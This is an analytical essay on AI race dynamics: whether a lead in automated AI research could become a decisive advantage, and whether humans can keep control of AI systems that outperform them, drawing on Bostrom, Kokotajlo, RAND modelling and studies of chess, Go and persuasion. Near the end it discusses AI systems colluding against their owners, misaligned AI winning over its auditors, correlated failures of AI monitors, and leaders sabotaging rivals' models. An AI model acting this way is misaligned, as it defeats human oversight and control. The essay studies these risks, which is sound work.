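A short pause sets a developer back only slightly. A two-week delay amounts to about half a point on the ECI, and GPT-6 Astra still took the lead when it came out. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have set OpenAI back further, since Anthropic was ahead again by November, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell because that model has no public score. Aschenbrenner hoped that a leader could "cash in" part of its lead by delaying for perhaps six months to work on safety. A delay that long would use up all of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra.

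Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its level of safety. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

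If the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's level of safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the follower chooses 0.3. The follower could win by cutting its safety level to just below 0.3, which would give it a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is equally good, so it gains nothing by cutting safety further. The chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If the lead were 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent.

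In the model, more teams can increase the danger, and so, surprisingly, can more information about who is ahead. The model fits OpenAI's behaviour poorly. OpenAI paused in August while Anthropic led the ECI, whereas the model predicts that it would cut corners to catch up. OpenAI may have known that Astra was about to put it ahead. The model also assumes a single finish line and no penalty short of disaster. A real company can lose customers or face new laws after a serious accident, and it can stop for two weeks without losing the race.

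## Would automating AI research turn a small lead into a large one?

A two-week pause puts an AI developer only slightly behind while progress is steady, but it could put the developer much further behind if AI systems did the research, because each better system would speed up work on the next. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that this feedback could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage, even over a rival following the same path.

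He imagines a project that takes a year to get from roughly human-level AI to "strong superintelligence". It reaches the "crossover" after nine months and finishes three months later. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for a reading group on the book, describes the crossover as the level where most inputs to further progress come from the AI itself. When the leader finishes, a rival that started six months later is still three months from the crossover.

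### A fixed lead on an accelerating path

Suppose capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is today's date and T is a future date. Capability doubles between twelve and six months before T, again over the next three months, and again over the six weeks after that. The formula reaches infinity at T, but no real technology can, so the formula can describe only the period before T.

A follower takes the same path three months behind. A year before T, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower. The ratio is 2 three months before T, 4 one month before, and 14 a week before. It grows even though the follower stays three months behind throughout.

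The 1/(T − t) growth in this example requires very strong feedback. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", his word for how hard the system is to improve. Suppose AI does all the design work, so that effort is proportional to capability. If recalcitrance stays constant, capability grows exponentially, and a follower a fixed time behind always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. For capability to follow 1/(T − t), recalcitrance has to halve every time capability doubles.

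The table compares three cases that start with the same capability and speed of improvement. The follower is always three months behind, and each entry is the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

| Months from start | Difficulty halves with each doubling | Difficulty stays the same | Difficulty rises 41% with each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
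| 11 | 4.00 | 1.28 | 1.20 |

Diminishing returns can therefore shrink the ratio even when AI does all the research. But switching from human to AI researchers could still cause a one-time increase in the ratio. If the doubling time fell from four months to one and the time lead stayed at three months, the ratio would rise from about 1.7 to 8.

Bostrom gives several reasons why AI systems might become easier to improve around human level. For example, a single missing idea might have been holding everything else back. Or a system might learn to read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed, and master a large library within weeks. The gain from reading is probably no longer available, since developers already train their models on much of the public internet.

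The time experiments take could also limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a project takes five weeks of thinking and programming and five weeks of running experiments on chips. An AI that does the first part ten times faster cuts the project from ten weeks to five and a half. Even if the first part took no time, the project would still take five weeks, unless the AI found ways to learn more from each experiment.

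If a shortage of chips kept capability from doubling more than once a month, a developer with a three-month lead could be at most eight times as capable as its follower. The shortage would not necessarily help the follower, though, because once every developer has plenty of automated researchers, the one with the most computing power for experiments may have the advantage.

### What happens if leaks stay slow

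So far the follower has stayed a fixed time behind the leader, but that lag also depends on how quickly the follower learns from the leader. In the earlier catch-up example, the leader's own research raised its capability at a rate of 1.0 a year and the follower's research raised its capability at 0.6, while copying closed the gap in log capability at a rate of 0.8 a year. The leader ended up six months ahead and 1.65 times as capable.

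If automation makes both sides' research ten times faster but knowledge still leaks at the old rate, the log gap settles at (10 − 6) ÷ 0.8 = 5. The time lead is still six months, but the leader is e⁵, or about 148, times as capable as the follower. If knowledge also leaks ten times faster, the capability ratio stays at 1.65 and the lead shrinks to about 18 days.

The ratio of 148 would take a long time to develop, however:

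| Time since research sped up | Leader's capability compared with the start | Ratio if leaks stay slow | Ratio if leaks speed up too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 3 months | 12 | 3.7 | 1.65 |
| 6 months | 148 | 7.3 | 1.65 |
| 12 months | 22,000 | 20 | 1.65 |

If both sides got the speed-up on the same day, the time lead would shrink at first, because the follower would need about four weeks instead of six months to reach the leader's current position. The lead would then grow back over several years, but progress might well hit some limit before that happened. The ratio of 7 after six months is therefore more useful than the final 148, though it is still much higher than 1.65.

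Nobody knows how much leaks would speed up. Bostrom points out that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe, so a project with fewer people might keep its secrets better. But a follower could use its own AI to break into the leader's computers or to work out what a stolen program does. The follower could also rent the leader's AI for its own research if the leader sold access without effective restrictions.

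### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake in it

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, relied on leaks staying slow. He started from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people thought that such gradual progress, spread over many projects, would prevent any of them from dominating the rest. Kokotajlo disagreed, and his argument had four steps:

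1. In the industrial era, a country with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered the world. He thought Germany in 1939, for example, could have beaten the whole world of 1910.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months is enough.
3. Spying and leaks will increase only slightly, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly.
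4. A project can live on money from investors, a parent company or a government for several years while it keeps its discoveries to itself.

He estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world, whether or not it used that ability.

The historical step in Kokotajlo's argument is weaker than it looks, because Germany in 1939 depended on fuel and materials that the economy of 1910 might not have been able to supply enough of. He also mistakenly equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, it would be equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. Six months would match his 30-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

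Christiano objected to the fourth step. Companies let others use their technology because customers pay for it, and the payments fund more research. A project that refuses to sell gives up that income, so it falls behind competitors that do sell.

Suppose two projects each have 10 billion dollars to spend this year. One sells its technology, and its budget triples every year as the market grows. The other keeps its technology to itself, and its backers raise its budget by 50 per cent every year. After three years, the first has an annual budget of 270 billion dollars and the second has about 34 billion. A project can survive without sales while AI is a small part of the economy, but this gets harder as its competitors' revenues grow rapidly.

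In practice, a company can partly avoid the choice between selling and hoarding by selling answers without revealing how it produces them. Another commenter on the post pointed this out, and most leading AI developers now do it. This brings in money, though customers may still learn something by training their own models on the answers (distillation). Kokotajlo suggested that a government could instead tax the fast-growing AI economy and spend the revenue on its own secret project.

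He later found a bigger mistake that he thought his critics had missed. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a leader has 300 secret ideas and the follower finds 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the follower starts finding 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader needs 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

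Faster progress therefore shortens both the lead a project has and the lead it needs. At ten times the speed, a three-year lead might have the same effect as a 30-year lead used to, but the leader's old three-year lead has shrunk to a few months. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small share of all progress, keeping a three-year lead is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

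A reader asked whether power might depend on a lead in ideas, in which case the leader would lose nothing if its lead shrank when measured in months. Kokotajlo thought this was possible. But 300 extra ideas are a much larger advantage over a rival with 1,000 ideas than over one with 10,000, so the number of extra ideas isn't a sufficient measure either. He still thought a single company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start could probably dominate.

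Kokotajlo's correction doesn't affect Bostrom's argument in the same way. In Bostrom's example, the follower speeds up only when it reaches the leader's earlier level of capability, so the time lead stays fixed. Kokotajlo's correction assumes that most progress is public and everyone speeds up together. Whether automation widens a lead depends a great deal on which assumption is more accurate.

### One project or the whole economy

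The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself until it overtook everyone else. He also thought people overestimate the distance between a dull human and a brilliant one, because they compare humans only with each other. If so, an AI might take years to reach the bottom of the human range and then only a month to reach the top.

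Hanson expected improvement to come from many places at once. In *Fund UberTool?*, he describes how one kind of tool helps people improve another, which may then help improve the first. Such a cycle can set off rapid progress, but it usually runs out quickly. He asks what would convince an investor that one company could keep such a cycle to itself until it was ready to take over the world.

They also disagreed about whether a few deep ideas could make an enormous difference. Hanson, who had worked in AI research for nine years, said he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices (quoted by KatjaGrace). That claim now looks too strong, given how much compute the transformer saved. But Google published the transformer's design, so Hanson was closer to the truth about how widely the benefits would spread.

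The transformer came from human researchers, who publish papers and change jobs. A discovery by an AI inside one company might spread more slowly. But a project must first reach the crossover, the point where its own AI contributes more to its improvement than the rest of the world's research does. Before then, as KatjaGrace points out, most of the project's improvement comes from outside, so the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar speed. *Superintelligence 6* also questions whether growing interest in a project would make it large enough to rival the whole world in useful inputs, since many projects attract more effort without coming close to that.

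In a guest note for Katja Grace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which would make it worth about 10 trillion dollars a year. The leading developers have since become much bigger. In early 2025, OpenAI was spending on research at a rate of about 13 billion dollars a year, so it would need to become about 750 times as productive to reach the same figure. That is still an enormous gain, but it is less implausible than the one in Christiano's example.

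A project might not need to match the world's output if one resource suddenly became much more valuable than everything else. Christiano gives the example of a company whose share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent in this way. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because other people would see the change coming and buy up the same resource.

### How strong the feedback is

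Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two rival blocs of countries that have AI able to do any human job. One part of the model follows the gap in technology, x, and the gap in how widely each bloc uses AI, z. When neither chips nor investment hold the blocs back, and any initial outside advantage has faded,

dx/dt = ax + bz  
dz/dt = mx + nz

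Here a and n show whether each gap tends to grow or shrink by itself, b is how much a bloc learns from using AI, and m is how much use rises when technology improves. If a and n are both negative, the gaps close only if a × n is greater than b × m. Suppose a and n are both −0.2, so a × n is 0.04. If b and m are both 0.1, b × m is 0.01 and the lead fades. If b and m are both 0.9, b × m is 0.81 and the lead grows without limit, even though each gap would close on its own.

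This condition doesn't include the length of the head start. In Sytsma's simulations with fast-moving investment, the blocs converged in about 20 per cent of runs whether the leader's initial advantage lasted three months or two years. But divergence was more severe with the longer head start. The leader's income grew to 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 62 per cent of runs with a two-year head start, compared with 46 per cent with a three-month one.

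These percentages depend on the ranges from which the simulation draws its numbers, so they aren't probabilities for the real world. The parameter *a* ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, and any positive value makes the technology gap grow faster as it gets larger. About five in eight runs would therefore diverge even without any other feedback.

Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.5 on an estimate by Eth and Davidson (2025) that automation could make software progress three to six times faster. But the calculation assumes that half of all software progress matters for the technology gap, that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, and that only the leader automates its research. A follower that automated a few months later could remove much of the effect. Sytsma also notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, as it does in the catch-up formula, the gap would settle at a very large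 size instead of growing forever.

Evidence from AI companies suggests that automation is advancing quickly but has not yet greatly sped up progress. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

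These two findings are consistent. If a quarter of the work in a project took no time and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only about a third faster. To double the pace, automation would have to remove half of the total time. The 26 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure the speed of research, and the next doubling of that share could speed up research more than the last one did.

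The public record doesn't show runaway leads either. If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, the ECI frontier should curve upwards and followers should fall further behind in points. But the frontier has risen steadily since September 2024, and Chinese developers show no clear sign of falling further behind. Claude Fable 5.2's score was unusually high, but one model isn't enough to establish a change. A speed-up that began inside a company that summer also might not show up in released models for many months.

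### What could a leader do with a large but brief advantage?

Suppose a leader's capability grows as 1/(T − t) until it hits a physical limit at 100 times its level a year before T, and a follower takes the same path three months later. When the leader reaches the limit, it is 26 times as capable as the follower. That ratio falls to about 18 after one month and about 9 after two, and the follower reaches the same limit at the end of the third. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those three months to stop the follower.

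Bostrom thinks automating AI research could turn a small lead into a large one by letting the leader disable competing projects. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years over Iraq and won the ground war in 100 hours.

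But the coalition spent more than five months assembling its forces before it attacked. A country whose designs were 20 years ahead of its rival's could not build and ship new aircraft in the 18 days before the rival had the same designs. It would have to use the weapons and factories it already had. A better plan for using existing missiles or drones could help within days, while a better missile would take much longer.

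Political control takes longer still. The United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in weapons and overthrew their government within weeks in 2001, but the Taliban were back in power 20 years later. The United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union even during its four-year atomic monopoly. A very capable AI also does not necessarily give any one party power. As KatjaGrace notes, copies of the same AI may work for many different owners, as usually happens when a company sells a useful technology.

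A company also has to deal with its own government. Christiano thought a state was more likely to seize a dominant AI company's assets than the company was to start stealing the world's resources. Kokotajlo worried more that a company, or the AI systems inside it, might gain control of a government through lobbying and persuasion. That would probably take longer than a few weeks, unless the company had built its influence beforehand.

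A brief lead is therefore most useful for things that software can do quickly and that rivals can't easily undo. The leader might break into a rival's data centres, destroy its models or corrupt its research. These attacks could turn a lead of weeks into one of months or years, but the victim might respond with force long before it had rebuilt its AI. Kokotajlo suggested that a project that had made its AI safe could use its lead more peacefully, by helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. Governments would need to agree on the ban before the project's lead ran out.

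## Can humans catch up with AI systems that pass them?

So far, the leader and the follower have both been companies or countries. AI systems can also pass the people who build and use them, as chess programs did about twenty years ago. Humans can't buy faster brains, but they have options that a rival company lacks, because they can own the AI system, switch it off or change the rules.

### Is it a race at all?

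A race needs a prize that several parties want. A chess program plays better than the world champion, but it gets nothing from winning, so it isn't competing with the champion for anything. The same goes for most uses of AI today. If a law firm replaces a junior lawyer with an AI system, the lawyer loses out to other people, at the firm and at the company that sold it the system, because the savings go to them.

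Humans and an AI system would compete for the same prize if the system had goals of its own that required things people also want, such as money, computing power or a say in whether anyone switches it off. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions one form this contest could take, in which an AI system with the wrong objectives wins over the people who are supposed to audit it.

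It is also unclear how many competitors humans would face. A million copies of one model start out identical, so they may make the same choices in the same situation, which a million human workers would not. But different owners give the copies different instructions. Rival campaigns, for example, can use the same model to argue for opposing candidates. AI systems would act as one competitor if they sided with each other against their owners, and as many separate competitors if each kept working for its user.

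People who own an AI system are more like shareholders, who don't need to be able to do the engineers' jobs, than like a competitor that has fallen behind, as DeepSeek is behind OpenAI. But few people own the leading systems. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could give power to whoever can get and use the best systems, probably those who already have the most resources. Even if everyone had equal access, power could go to the suppliers, who decide which views their models can be used to promote. Most people would be the leader's customers and have little control over it.

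### Learning from a better player

The best evidence on whether people can learn from a superhuman program comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a later program, KataGo, to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. Players' decisions improved little over the first 66 years, then improved substantially once superhuman programs appeared.

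The players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99 per cent of games no longer match any sequence in the record. Original moves improved most. Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than familiar moves. Afterwards it scored only 0.09 points lower, even though familiar moves had improved by 0.60.

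This narrowed the gap between professionals and KataGo, at least in the first 60 moves, the only ones Shin and colleagues studied. They judged every move by the same program, so they didn't measure whether professionals also gained on the best program of the day. If players close 20 points of a 100-point gap while a newer program moves another 50 points ahead, the players have improved but the gap has grown to 130 points. According to the catch-up formula, players who mostly copy programs can close part of the gap but can't overtake them.

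How much people learn from an AI depends on what they can see of its reasoning. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, concludes that observing an AI's reasoning seems to improve human decisions. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes how researchers extracted ideas from inside DeepMind's AlphaZero that were missing from human games. They taught these ideas to four elite grandmasters, whose performance improved. Four players is a tiny sample, and few people have as much background knowledge to build on. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that a chess program's evaluations often have limited practical value for human players. A program may rate a position as winning because it has found 15 exact moves in a row, which doesn't help a player who can't find them all.

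Imitation works worst when the leader's advantage is speed. Hackenburg and colleagues had people and AI systems try to change strangers' views on British policies in text conversations. On a scale of 0 to 100, random members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

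The coached debaters could see what made the AI persuasive, and they learned to make 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. But their effect on opinions grew by only one point, which could be chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. They couldn't type as fast as the AI, which wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

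### Teams of people and machines

Followers can also use the leader's technology instead of copying it. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player consulted a computer. In "freestyle" tournaments from 2005, teams could combine any number of people and programs, and two amateurs won the first of a series of eight. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) says that teams of humans and machines consistently came first in these events, although the programs were already superhuman.

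The teams' advantage may have been small. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a stronger 2013 program to compare their games with those of computers playing alone in the same years. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 program's moves, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

Once chess programs were strong enough, people's skill at chess mattered less and their skill at choosing and configuring programs mattered more. Programs then took over some of that work. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a DeepMind system that combines up to ten chess programs and plays better than AlphaZero alone. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program finished first and the best team that included a human came third.

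Correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, shows how little room remains for humans to improve on computers' play. Jon Edwards won the world championship that ended in 2022 by winning two games and drawing 14. One win followed an opponent's apparent clerical error, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reported that, apart from that player's forfeits, the 120 games without Edwards produced only one win. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards recalls beating opponents a few years earlier with moves that their programs had missed. In the final, he tried slow manoeuvring instead, but his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50.

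These draws don't prove that the humans contributed nothing. If both sides have excellent programs and chess is a draw with good play, a small human contribution will rarely change the result.

Shoresh and Loewenstein measured the contribution of a weaker partner by simulation. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateurs, with an engine called Leela that had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, the average scores against a third program were:

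| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong chess program | 0.48–0.50 |
| Team managed by a program trained to judge which partner to trust | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The strongest chess program used as a manager would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but it helped the team barely more than a much weaker version did. A manager's ability to judge which partner to trust mattered more than its skill at chess. When Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with much stronger versions, neither kind of practical manager could make the team better than the stronger Leela alone. The oracle still could, so the weaker partner still offered some valuable moves, but the practical managers couldn't identify them.

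This problem explains how a team can do worse than its AI, even though the human could accept every answer. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 diagnoses by an AI system. She corrects half of its mistakes, but also overrules one in 25 of its correct answers. If the AI is right 900 times, she corrects 50 diagnoses and spoils 36, leaving 914 right. If a better AI is right 980 times, she corrects 10 and spoils 39, leaving 951 right, which is fewer than the AI gets right alone. If she is as good at her job as before, she should stop overruling any AI that is right more than about 93 per cent of the time.

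Experiments in many fields fit this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, which would put the average team ahead of about 70 per cent of people working unaided. But teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. The same researchers found a shortfall of 0.23 in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that, in the 2024 analysis, people tended to help when they were better than the AI and often did harm when they were worse.

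Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and they varied widely. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that something else about those experiments could explain the result. Practice may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments in the 2024 study. Teams tended to do better than either the human or the AI alone when people saw the AI's explanations and also learned whether its answers had been right. They tended not to when people saw explanations but got no feedback. Most experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI, so they may understate what an experienced team can do.

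### Can people improve faster than the machines?

To overtake AI at a task without its help, people would have to improve faster than it does. Human chess players have improved a lot, but slowly. In the first world championship match, in 1886, 75 per cent of the games had a winner, compared with under 25 per cent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five matches. The Spectator attributes the difference to modern players making far fewer mistakes. A specialised computer beat the world champion in 1997, and nine years later a program on an ordinary desktop computer did the same.

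AI also seems to be passing humans at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI was no more persuasive than the average human communicator and could not match professional debaters. In their own first two experiments, none of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average. People might improve more over several years than from eight hours of coaching, but the AI systems would improve over those years too. AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, has grown faster than any training programme extends a person's.

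Humans can still move to tasks where the AI's experience counts for little, as the lagging country does in the leapfrogging model. Chess players did this when they switched from choosing moves to choosing programs, which kept them useful for some years, until programs could do that too. People may keep finding new tasks, but each will help only until AI learns it.

### Being outperformed and losing power

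None of this has hurt human chess. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, points out that the world championship has larger audiences than ever, because people value the players and their effort. Organisers also keep computers out of human tournaments. But chess is an unusually comforting example. An employer who wants accurate accounts has no reason to value the effort behind them, so an accountant, unlike Carlsen, can lose her income to a better program.

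Losing jobs to AI is different from humanity losing control to it, but some people think the first will lead to the second, because a gap in skill will keep widening once it opens and power goes to the more capable side. They often point to chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on the decisions of a more intelligent species. Others reply that chimpanzees never controlled the resources humans depended on, while humans control the computers AI runs on, as well as the money, the courts and the armies, and can use one AI system to check another.

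The second view is right that less capable people often control more capable ones. Shareholders can dismiss engineers whose work they don't understand, and elected ministers give orders to generals. Humans can still stop AI systems, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* expects people to remain useful for setting objectives, handling exceptions and governing AI systems, even when intervening in individual decisions does more harm than good.

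However, the results on human-AI teams give owners a reason to stop intervening. If human checks make decisions worse, a company that removes them will do better than one that keeps them. After removing enough checks, owners might still have the legal right to overrule their AI but no longer know when they should, even though no AI system had seized control. Governments could require human checks, but companies would then have to accept worse results in return for control.

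Using AI systems to check each other helps only if they fail in different ways. Suppose each of two AI auditors misses one harmful plan in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one plan in 100 gets past both, but if they miss the same plans, the second auditor adds nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues faced this problem on a small scale when they used a model from one family to check an analysis done mostly by AI agents from another. They warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

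Persuasion is a more direct threat to control, because owners act on what they believe. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, how strongly people felt the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. But among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect also depended on paid volunteers giving their attention, typically for 14 minutes. Lasting control of public opinion therefore looks difficult, but a temporary change of mind would be enough if it led someone to give an AI system powers that nobody could later take back.
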